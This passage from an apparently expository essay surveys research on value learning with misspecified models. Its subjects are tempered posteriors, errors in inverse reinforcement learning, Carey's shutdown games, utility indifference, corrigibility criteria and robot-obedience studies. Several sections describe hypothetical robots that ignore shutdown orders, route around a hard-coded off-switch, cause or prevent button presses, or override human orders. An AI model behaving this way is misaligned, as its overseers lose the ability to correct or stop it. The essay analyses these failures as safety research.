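With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Statisticians call η the learning rate and the result a tempered or generalised posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order and predicts each point using a hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior on the earlier points. It keeps the η with the lowest expected total error, where the error on each point is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In one of their curve-fitting examples, SafeBayes picked an η of about 0.4, and predictions improved greatly. When the model was correct, it did hardly worse than Bayes' rule.

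For the coins, tempering delays false confidence. With η = 0.1, the odds of 800,000 to 1 in favour of 30 per cent over 80 per cent shrink to about 4 to 1, but they are back at 800,000 to 1 after 1,000 tosses. For the two equally wrong hypotheses, the odds of 59,000 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1, and a typical imbalance takes 10,000 tosses to restore them. Either delay could help a lot if a human needs time to correct a machine. But η multiplies every log likelihood by the same positive number, so it can't change which hypothesis fits best. It also leaves a prior of zero at zero. Tempering worked for the curves because the model already contained a good hypothesis.

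Huggins and Miller instead draw many new datasets at random from the original, with replacement, compute a posterior from each and average the results. When two models are equally wrong, the averaged probability of each settles at one half if the new datasets are small enough compared with the original. If the new datasets are as large as the original, it can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, which is still less extreme than the ordinary posterior. When one of the models is right, averaging makes the learner slightly more cautious. This method, too, only redistributes belief among the listed models.

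In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) compared SafeBayes with three other ways of setting η. They mainly checked whether a range assigned, for example, 95 per cent probability contains its target that often, since under misspecification the true figure can be far lower. All four methods did well in some of their examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. A method designed to calibrate these ranges tended to do best. However, the target is the parameter with the smallest KL divergence, so for a value learner, even a perfectly calibrated range would describe the best predictor of the human's behaviour, which may have little to do with what she wants.

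### Frequent choices and costly ones

When a robot learns from choices, its data consist of situations and what the human did in them. The divergence of a hypothesis is then an average over situations:

D = Σ f(s) · D(s), with the sum over all situations s

Here f(s) is how often the robot observes situation s, and D(s) is how far the hypothesis's predictions diverge from the human's actual behaviour in that situation. The formula does not account for how much is at stake in each situation.

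Take a robot that sorts a woman's old papers after watching her do it. Of every 100 papers, 99 are flyers and one is a legal document, such as the deed to her house. She throws away 80 per cent of the flyers. She throws away 5 per cent of the documents, because she doesn't always notice what they are. The robot has two hypotheses about her objective, neither of which is quite right:

| | Share of papers | She throws away | Hypothesis A predicts | Hypothesis B predicts |
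|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flyers** | 99% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| **Documents** | 1% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

Under A, all paper is the same to her, as a reward function without a feature for legal importance would imply. Under B, she wants to keep documents but is less keen to get rid of flyers than she really is. B is the better guide to action because a robot that believes it keeps documents and throws away flyers, as she would want, while a robot that believes A throws away both.

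A predicts better than B. It is badly wrong about documents, with a divergence of 1.34, but documents are only 1 per cent of the data, so its average divergence is 0.013. B is slightly wrong about almost everything, and its average divergence is 0.091. After 100 papers in these proportions, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 in favour of A. B would predict better only if documents made up more than about 6 per cent of the papers, and this threshold does not depend on how much a lost deed would cost her.

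The stakes do affect how the robot acts, because it maximises expected reward over the whole posterior. Suppose that binning a document gains 1 unit if A is true and loses 10,000 if B is true. At odds of 2,200 to 1 in favour of A, the robot still keeps the document, because binning it has an expected value of about −3.5 units. But the odds grow exponentially with the number of papers while the stakes stay fixed, so by around the 120th paper the robot is confident enough to throw the deed away. With those beliefs, it also expects little benefit from asking her first.

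Minimizing KL divergence does sometimes select the hypothesis that is best for the task. Grünwald and van Ommen note that in standard linear models, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence also has the smallest average squared error. That average covers only the situations the learner happens to see. In classification, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence can have a higher average error than another hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford considered fixing their learner by adding all mixtures of its hypotheses to the model. The posterior would then converge, but possibly to a mixture that misclassifies more often than the best original classifier.

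### An objective and a human model

In value learning, a hypothesis is a pair (θ, m) of an objective θ and a human model m, which together predict what the human will do. If the designers list the right objective but the wrong human model, the true pair is missing from the prior. The posterior then concentrates on the pair that best predicts the human's behavior, and that pair can contain a different objective.

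Steinhardt and Evans simulated such a case for a 2017 post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to write a paper. She cares about finishing it, but she procrastinates until the last day. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, so after watching her relax for six days, this learner is very confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finishes it, the learner attributes her earlier behaviour to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns close to its starting value. A second learner also considers that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

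The second learner's wider prior means it can infer less from the same behaviour. Until the last day, a procrastinator who cares and an efficient person who doesn't care both leave the paper unwritten, so six days of relaxing hardly distinguish them. Inferring anything from behaviour would be harder still if the human models included someone who always does the opposite of what she wants. Adding human models makes a learner less likely to exclude the truth, but designers then need other evidence to separate the objectives.

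Steinhardt and Evans describe several more ways a model of human behavior can be wrong. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew this concludes that she wanted a walk. A learner that ignores forgetting concludes that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. A man who takes a drug that doesn't work may have a false belief about it, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. The learner may also misjudge what counts as an action. For example, it is debatable whether a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked reveals anything about his values.

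Accurate predictions don't rule out such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. Suppose this hypothesis gives a probability of 0.99 to another boring day, and so 0.01 to what she does on day 100. The rival hypothesis has her goal right but is slightly wrong about how she works towards it, and it gives each day's action a probability of only 0.9. If the learner initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, it will still favour the one that she enjoys boring tasks by about 140 to 1 after day 100 reveals her goal.

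One could object that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone who studies for an exam revises the topics she finds hard, and a learner that had correctly inferred her goal could predict such details better. Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but warn against relying on it. For years, language models that counted short sequences of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists were confident that the structure existed. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right, which would shift weight from frequent observations to informative ones.

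In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate analysed how wrong a human model can be before the inferred objective is wrong too. They covered the three most common models: optimal behaviour, noisy (Boltzmann) rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand, for instance because both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. An error in the human model is tolerable if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. For each model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be tolerable.

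A learner that assumes noisy rationality can rank options correctly even if it assumes the wrong noise level. In this model, the log odds that a person picks the first of two options are β times the difference in reward. If her true β is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it infers differences that are all three times too large, which leaves their order unchanged. A learner that only needs to identify the best option in each choice can also be wrong about the form of the noise, provided that she picks the best option most often. The ranking can be wrong if she is more careful in some situations than in others, because the learner will then mistake care for strength of preference.

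Mistakes about how people value the future can have larger effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild misspecification, for instance of the discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a woman discounts the future by a factor of 0.98 per day, and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner sees how much effort she is willing to make today for something she will receive in a year, and infers how much she values it. Its estimate is too low by a factor of (0.99/0.98)³⁶⁵, or about 41. If it only sees her make choices with that same one-year delay, the wrong discount factor and reward together predict her choices as well as the right ones, so no amount of such data will correct the estimate.

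## A sign error in the reward model: Carey's shutdown games

The paper-sorting robot went wrong gradually, as evidence pushed it towards a bad hypothesis. A robot can also go wrong before it sees any evidence, if all its hypotheses favour the same harmful action. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replied to "The Off-Switch Game" with a series of small games about such a robot, whose only fault is that its reward model has a plus sign where its programmers meant a minus.

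### One decision, two reward functions

The human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can't see θ but has the correct prior over it. It chooses between a safe action, which is worth 1 to the human and ends the game, and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends one of the two before the robot chooses, but the robot can ignore her.

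The robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1, whatever θ is. Under the faulty function, the plan is worth 2 + 52θ, and the robot doesn't know that the function might be wrong. In both cases the robot updates its beliefs about θ on her orders and maximises expected reward. It assumes that she gives the best order except in a fraction ε of cases, below 1 per cent, when she picks one at random.

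If p is the robot's probability that θ is 1, the plan's expected value under the correct reward function is 2 − 52p. This beats the safe action only if p is below 1/52 (about 1.9 per cent). The robot starts at p = 0.5, so it won't try the plan unprompted. If the human recommends the plan, p falls below 0.5 per cent and the robot goes ahead.

With the faulty reward function, the plan has an expected value of 2 + 52p. This lies between 2 and 54 for every possible p, so the plan always beats the safe action. Her orders could influence the robot only by changing p, so they cannot change its choice. Even telling the robot the true θ would not help. When θ is 1, the plan is worth −50 to her, but the robot values it at 54.

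The value of p never changes. Under the faulty function, the plan is best for both values of θ, so the robot expects the same orders in either case. If she recommends the safe action, the robot treats this as a random mistake, which is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1.

Her best policy is to recommend the plan exactly when θ is 0, which gives:

| | Probability | Robot's choice | Value to her | Contribution |
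|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct function, θ = 0** | 45% | Plan | 2 | 0.90 |
| **Correct function, θ = 1** | 45% | Safe action | 1 | 0.45 |
| **Faulty function, θ = 0** | 5% | Plan | 2 | 0.10 |
| **Faulty function, θ = 1** | 5% | Plan | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the robot never had the bug. She would do better not to switch the robot on.

### Adding a shutdown order

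Carey next gives the human a second chance. After choosing the plan but before it takes effect, the robot enters a "button state", in which the human can order it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0.

The button has no effect on a faulty robot that weighs this order like any other. The robot expects 28 from carrying on (the average of 2 and 54) and 0 from shutting down. Shutdown is a mistake under its reward model whatever θ is, so the order again gives it no information. The loss of 50 still happens in 5 per cent of cases, and the game still has a negative value under every human policy.

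The off-switch game explains the difference between the two robots. The correct robot starts with even odds that the plan is worth +2 or −50, so its incentive to wait for a rational human is min(25, 1) = 1. The faulty robot starts with even odds on +2 and +54. Because both values are positive, it has no incentive to wait.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down in the button state whenever the human orders it to. The robot knows this and otherwise chooses as before. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts the plan anyway. A correct robot follows her recommendation, for a value of 1, and a faulty one is shut down, for a value of 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she also uses her knowledge of θ and lets the plan run when θ is 0, she can get 1.45, nearly as much as from a robot that never has the bug.

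### A way round the button

The hard-coded response works because the faulty robot has to pass through the button state to carry out its plan. Carey's next game adds a detour that lets the robot carry out the same plan without giving her a chance to stop it.

The faulty robot takes the detour because, although it doesn't expect her to want a shutdown, she might order one by accident. If she slips 1 per cent of the time and then picks one of four possible orders at random, the chance of an accidental shutdown is 0.25 per cent, so the robot expects to lose 0.07 units by passing through the button state. That is a very weak incentive to avoid the state, but the robot has no reason to pass through it, and the game's value is negative again.

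In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) makes shutdown more attractive by giving the robot a reward of 100 for it. The faulty robot now goes to the button state and shuts down, but so does the correct one, because nothing else it could do is worth as much. Shutdown is worth 0 to the human, so the robot is harmless but never does anything for her.

A large reward for shutdown could also be dangerous. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove that an agent will use resources to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if the reward is too low, and to make them press it if the reward is too high. An agent that can't reach the button itself might do harm deliberately so that its programmers shut it down.

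### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 proposal, utility indifference, tries to set the reward exactly between these extremes. The agent receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. The reference article *Utility indifference* calls this the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem and says it was unsuccessful.

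Carey tests what he calls a very naive version. Once the robot is in the button state, shutting down gives it a reward of 2 − 52θ or 2 + 52θ, depending on which reward function it has. The robot now loses nothing by being shut down, so its choice at the start depends on how the detour around the button affects its reward. If the detour lowers its reward by 0.01, the faulty robot goes to the button state, the human shuts it down, and she can get 0.9 from the game as before. If the detour raises its reward by 0.01, the robot takes it and no human policy has a positive value. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's hardware.

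The compensation could instead match the value the robot expects from avoiding shutdown altogether, and be updated as circumstances change. The robot would then often be exactly indifferent between its best options, so its choice would be undefined. If the programmers broke ties in favor of deferring to the human, the robot would defer in every button state, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

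Soares and colleagues analyse a more careful version and find other faults. They combine a utility function for normal operation, U_N, with one for shutdown, U_S. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

The correction f depends on what the agent has done because a fixed reward might not keep the agent indifferent when its prospects change. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery would have a new reason to avoid shutdown. With the correction, the expected utility of each action is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, and the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

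The agent also won't make even a tiny sacrifice to keep the button working. Suppose it writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. The agent skips that work, however bad the consequences would be according to U_S, because f compensates it for them in advance.

The other fault is that the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then implies heads, so the agent values this option at 10 and builds the arm.

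Carey and Everitt describe a later variant, causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's options as though something outside its control had set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that ignore the instruction, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. They wrote in 2023 that no known algorithm gives a system an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

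### The criteria for corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. For the shutdown problem, they ask for a utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
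3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

Carey uses the first four, and his games violate each of them:

| Criterion | Game that violates it |
|---|---|
| **Shuts down when told to** | The robot weighs the shutdown order like any other |
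| **Doesn't prevent a press** | The detour, with no compensation or with compensation and a gain of 0.01 |
| **Doesn't cause a press** | The reward of 100 for shutting down |
| **Builds only agents that obey** | The same detour games |

The detour games count against the fourth criterion because taking the detour is equivalent to the robot removing its own shutdown mechanism.

### The premise that fails

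According to Carey, the earlier theorems fail here because they assume the robot has the correct posterior over θ. One of these is the result in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) that a robot which sometimes overrides orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ, but the function it uses to turn θ into a reward is wrong, which changes the reward functions it considers possible. It should divide its belief between the plan being worth 2 and it being worth −50, but it divides it between 2 and 54. When θ is 0, the correct and faulty functions both give 2, so the true reward is still in the robot's support. The true reward is missing when θ is 1, which is when the human loses 50.

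The sign error would have been harmless if the range of θ had been symmetric. Suppose θ could also be −1, with the same prior probability as 1. For θ = −1, 0 and 1, the correct function then gives the plan values of 54, 2 and −50, and the faulty one gives it −50, 2 and 54, so the possible rewards and their probabilities are the same. When the human orders a shutdown because the plan's value to her is −50, the faulty robot concludes that θ is −1. It is wrong about θ but right about the reward, so it behaves as a correct robot would. In Carey's games, the sign error is harmful because it removes the true reward from the support.

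Soares and colleagues had already described a similar case in words. An agent is uncertain how to give humans the most internal satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist being switched off because every hypothesis it considers favours drugging people.

Slower updating would not help here as it would have with the sorting robot, whose owner would have had more time to step in, because the robot with the sign error would not obey a shutdown order at any stage. But this kind of failure should be easier to find in advance. A designer could check whether any value of θ would make the robot obey a shutdown order and, if none would, treat that as a sign of a bug.

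The game's negative value depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the robot is faulty with probability q, the human's best policy in the original game earns 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 5.9 per cent. At 1 per cent, she gets about 1.25, so the robot is well worth having. But a faulty robot ignores her whatever the value of q, and a larger possible loss would make the game's value negative at a much lower q. Carey adds that a mistaken prior or discount rate can cause similar problems.

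### Relying on one small module

In a comment on the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser agrees that misspecification is a real problem but objects that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly", although some methods are more fragile than others. The adviser adds that, as far as they know, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never believed their framework solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

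Some failures of assistance games are easier to repair than the sign error. The post describes a game of 100 rounds in which one plan is worth −1 per round and another is worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad plan and the human tells it to shut down, it stays on because it might still find something useful to do in the other 99 rounds. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, since the robot then has no reason to ignore an order to shut down. More answers wouldn't help a robot with the sign error, because no answer could change what it does.

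In reply to the objection, Carey accepts that something must work for a shutdown button to work. But he argues that the button shouldn't depend on a correct prior, a correct reward function and a correct way of classifying actions all at once, because people need it most when everything else has failed. Exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable, so real designers will use many approximations, each of which could introduce an error. Carey points out that the trial period Milli and colleagues propose, in which the robot tests how well it predicts the human's orders, checks for one kind of error and leaves the others undetected.

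He would rather have shutdown depend on a small, simple module whose code people could rigorously verify. The rest of the system would have to meet three conditions, even if its reward function, prior or set of actions is wrong:

- the module can override its actions;
- it has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has some small incentive to keep the module.

Carey was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when it announced his work in *New paper*. In that announcement, MIRI also argues that a system with a learned utility function still needs additional safeguards.

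The case for such a module seems strong to the extent that programmers can say precisely what it should do. They can check that a shutdown command stops the motors, but they have no agreed specification against which to check a prior over human preferences. However, verifying the module only guarantees what happens once the command reaches it. In Carey's games, the hard-coded response works perfectly, yet the faulty robot avoids it by taking the detour. The second and third conditions concern the incentives of the part of the system that might be faulty, so checking the module's code can't establish that they hold.

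Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets all three conditions within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't present one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks separate safety objectives above the task.

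## Missing features: simulated orders and a robot arm

The robot with the sign error took the right things into account but got one backwards. Designers can also leave something out. Many reward-learning systems describe each option by a list of features, such as speed or distance from a table, and learn how much weight the human puts on each. If she cares about something that isn't on the list, no setting of the weights is right. Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with a robot that takes orders. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied it with a robot arm that people can push.

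### When disobedience pays

In the game that Milli and colleagues analyse, the robot faces a new set of actions in every round. The human orders one of them, and the robot then takes that action or a different one. The reward for action a is θ · φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ lists the weights she gives them. Only she knows θ. She is noisily rational and orders action a with probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(a) / β), so here a larger β means more mistakes.

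Two quantities describe the robot's behaviour:

- obedience, the probability that the robot follows the order;
- autonomy advantage, Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain has to come from disobeying. If the robot's model is correct, disobeying can't lower its expected reward, because it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward given everything it has seen.

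The robot can do better than a human who knows her own preferences because her mistakes vary from round to round while her preferences stay the same. If she has chosen the quicker route on 28 of the last 30 mornings, today's order for the slower one is probably a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage approaches the average reward she loses through her mistakes, which is the maximum possible. The rate at which it obeys her falls to the share of her orders that are actually best. Always obeying is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. The robot has more to gain in the end from a human who makes more mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from her orders.

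All of this requires the true θ to be in the support of the robot's prior. If it isn't, the autonomy advantage can become what Milli and colleagues call "the rebellion regret".

### Orders that no hypothesis explains

Their first lemma is that the robot never follows an order unless some θ in its set makes that order the single best action. This is because the robot's estimate of θ is always a member of the set, and the robot takes the action that is best under that estimate.

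Their example has two features and three actions, whose feature values are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. If s is the sum of the two weights, the actions are worth −s, 0 and s. The third action is best when s is positive, the first is best when s is negative, and all three tie when s is zero. The second action is therefore never the single best one, so a robot with this model won't prefer it to both of the others, whatever the human says.

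If the robot's model were correct, such an order could only be a mistake. But suppose the designers left out a third feature, and the actions' full descriptions are [−1, −1, 0], [0, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 0]. A human with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 values them at −0.4, 1 and 0.4. She has a good reason to order the second action, but the order looks senseless to the robot, much as a sound moral verdict might to an agent whose list of theories omits the consideration behind it. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the second action is most likely under the robot's model when s is zero. The robot therefore concludes that she hardly cares which of the three actions it takes, and even a very slight preference inferred from her other orders then determines its choice.

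How soon the robot overrides her also depends on how it estimates θ. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the θ that makes her orders most probable and ignores the prior. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows her first order if some θ makes that order the single best action. They have to cap the size of the weights, because scaling them up always makes such an order slightly more probable. A Bayesian robot may not follow her first order, since its prior can outweigh a single order. A wrong β doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, because it only rescales the robot's estimate of θ. The Bayesian robot is optimal when the model is right, but the maximum-likelihood robot is safer at the start.

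### How much a missing feature costs

The simulations use 10 actions and 10 features, and β is 2. The human's weights and the features of the actions are random draws from a standard normal distribution. Milli and colleagues compared a maximum-likelihood robot that had too few or too many features with one that had the right list.

A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have done better with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than it would have with the right model. It still gained from its autonomy and converged to the maximum advantage, because it could represent the true θ by giving the irrelevant features zero weight.

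The settings are simple enough to calculate the size of the long-run effect for a human who weights each of the ten features 1 or −1. In that calculation, which is not from the paper, her orders are worth about 3.4 per round on average, and about half of them are the best available.

| Features the robot can see | Its reward per round | Advantage over obeying |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4.9 | +1.4 |
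| **8** | 4.4 | +0.9 |
| **5** | 3.4 | about 0 |
| **3** | 2.7 | −0.8 |

The robot can therefore miss nearly half of what she cares about and still be worth having. This is an easy case because the features vary independently. The robot learns the right relative weights for the features it sees, and its only mistake is to treat her other reasons as noise and override them. If a missing feature is correlated with a visible one, the robot also learns the wrong weight for the visible one.

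### A test for missing features

The robot can use the lemma to check its list of features. A maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost any first order, so if it often wouldn't, its model is probably wrong. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey for a burn-in period of ten rounds. For each order, the robot fits θ to that order alone and checks whether the order comes out as the best action. If the share of orders that pass is not close to one, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its estimate. In the simulations, the test raised the advantage of robots with missing features and did not lower it when the list was complete.

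The test detects large omissions more easily than small ones. With one visible feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best under any weight, so the robot soon receives an order it can't explain. With nine visible features and ten actions, geometry guarantees that practically every action is best for some set of weights. The robot can then explain any order, and the test can't detect that a tenth feature is missing. This does little harm in these simulations, because a robot with nine features still does much better than one that obeys, but it would matter if the tenth feature were the one with high stakes.

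Based on their results, Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of too many features. A longer list is less likely to leave something out, but the same geometry limits this advice. A robot with nine irrelevant features could also explain every order and pass the test.

Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot passes the burn-in test with a perfect score. In each round the human chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. A programming error makes the robot represent both as a single action, a, and it performs a⁻ whenever it decides on a. During the burn-in period the human orders a⁺ every time. The robot records each order as an order for a, can predict all of them, and concludes that its model is sound. It then performs a⁻ in every later round. If a⁺ is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

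A missing feature can similarly prevent a model from distinguishing between situations. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies a learner, called the leader, that has to anticipate how another agent will respond to it and infers that agent's reward from its behaviour, using a fixed set of features. In one experiment, the true reward includes products of two state variables, but the model contains only their squares. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares and opposite products, so terms built from squares have the same value in both states. The paper notes that this problem disappears in a small discrete world, where designers can give every state its own feature.

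The results on superfluous features agree with those of Milli and colleagues. The leader's average return was −131.8 when the model contained two unnecessary product terms and −130.9 when it contained five (closer to zero is better). Both beat a baseline that ignores the leader's influence on the other agent. The experiment with missing product terms is harder to interpret because the exact method intended as a benchmark became unstable, with returns between −171 and −156, and the runs with a misspecified model used only three random seeds.

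### A robot arm that people can push

The orders in these simulations come from a formula, but Bobu and colleagues worked with real people and a seven-jointed robot arm that carries a cup across a table. The arm plans a path that minimises a weighted sum of features, such as its height above the table. If someone pushes the arm along the way, it changes the weights and replans the rest of the path.

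Earlier methods assumed that every push was about a feature in the arm's model. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the model has no feature for distance from people. If her push also lowers the cup slightly, the arm infers that she wants the cup nearer to the table. It then follows a lower path that is no further from her than before.

Bobu and colleagues noticed that such a push is an inefficient way to lower a cup. Their arm compares the effort she made with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows:

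β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is her push, u\* is the easiest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. The result is an estimate of how rational she seems. (A larger β means *fewer* mistakes here, the reverse of Milli and colleagues' convention.)

In a simplified example, the push is a force in three dimensions and height is the only known feature. If she pushes down with 3 units of force and sideways with half a unit, the easiest equivalent is 3 units straight down, and β̂ is 3 / (2 × 0.25) = 6. If she pushes down with 3 units and away from herself with 4, the easiest equivalent is the same, but β̂ is 3 / (2 × 16), or about 0.09, because the second push is poorly explained as a correction to height. The arm does the same calculation with the torques on its joints, separately for each feature.

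The arm then converts β̂ into a probability w that the push concerned something it knows, and scales its learning accordingly:

new weights = old weights − α · w · (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The weights are penalties, and α sets the size of the step. With w = 1 this is the older method, and with w = 0 the arm learns nothing from the push. The tempered posteriors described earlier also slow learning, but they discount all evidence equally, whereas this method discounts mainly the pushes that fit badly.

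To measure β̂ on real pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once per run to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards the researchers computed β̂ as if the arm's model had included only some of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the included ones noticeably, so the older method would have learned incorrectly from them.

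### The user study

The main study had 12 participants aged 18 to 30, recruited on campus. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. Each of them tried both methods, in random order and without knowing how either worked, on four tasks:

| | Arm has the relevant feature | Arm lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup too high above the table** | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| **Cup at the wrong angle** | Task 3 | Task 4 |

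The researchers showed participants the arm's faulty path and the path they should teach it. Participants then had one practice round and two recorded rounds with each method. In tasks 2 and 4, they also had to correct any unwanted changes the arm made after a push.

When the arm lacked the relevant feature, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired path than the old method did (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less during the task (p = 0.0025). When the arm had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). The study had only 12 participants, so this is weak evidence that the extra caution does no harm when the feature is present.

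Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), for instance having to undo fewer of their own corrections. They did not rate the arm as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because in half the tasks neither method could learn what the participants were trying to teach.

The conditions were also favourable because the arm's conversion from β̂ to a probability came from the first experiment, in which the researchers knew which pushes concerned a missing feature and labelled them. Those examples covered both features omitted in the main study, height and angle. A designer who has overlooked a feature can't collect labelled examples of people trying to correct it. In their follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*,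 Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) say that the method's settings can have "profound effects" without this calibration, and that they don't yet know how to automate it.

### Wrong in both directions

The follow-up also covers demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The arm can learn after the demonstration ends, so there is time for a fuller calculation. It keeps a joint probability distribution over 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

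If β were fixed, a poor fit shared by all the hypotheses would cancel out of the posterior, as it did for the coins. When β can vary, the poor fit leads to a low estimate of β. The demonstration then hardly favours one objective over another, so the arm's posterior stays close to its prior.

Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The arm's model had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Inference worked as intended in two of the four cases. In one, people kept the cup away from the laptop, and the arm inferred the right objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. In the other, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the arm had no feature. The arm's posterior was then spread almost evenly over the objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

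In the third case, people again kept the cup away from themselves, but they started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these paths, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that kept clear of their bodies, which went close to the laptop, and the arm correctly treated these demonstrations as poorly explained. When all twelve demonstrations were combined, its confidence was low, although it still favoured the laptop as the explanation.

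The arm made the opposite error in the fourth case, where people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an objective it did have a feature for. By that feature's definition, the best path drops straight to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like noise, and the arm could identify the objective from all twelve demonstrations but not from a single one.

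More demonstrations helped in both cases, but they have to be varied. If every demonstration had started where the same route avoided both the person and the laptop, a thousand of them would only have raised the probability of the laptop explanation. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach, and expect it to be worse for richer models, in which some hypothesis can nearly always explain a given input. They add that you can't tell from a low β whether the objective is missing or the human model is wrong. Their experiments involved only simple movements and a handful of features.

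### Learning less and deferring more

Once the arm finds that it can't explain a person's action, it still needs a rule for how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest different rules for different settings. When a robot and a person share a task, such as carrying an object, the robot might stop and ask for clarification. When the robot works alone and a person occasionally corrects it, it might ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on.

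The arm in the user study follows a softened form of the second rule. In task 4, it gives way while a person pushes it but learns little from the push, then continues with the cup still at the wrong angle. It avoids learning something false about height, but it doesn't do what the person wanted. Milli and colleagues' robot responds to similar evidence in the opposite way. If its model fits a person's orders badly, it stops relying on the model and obeys the orders.

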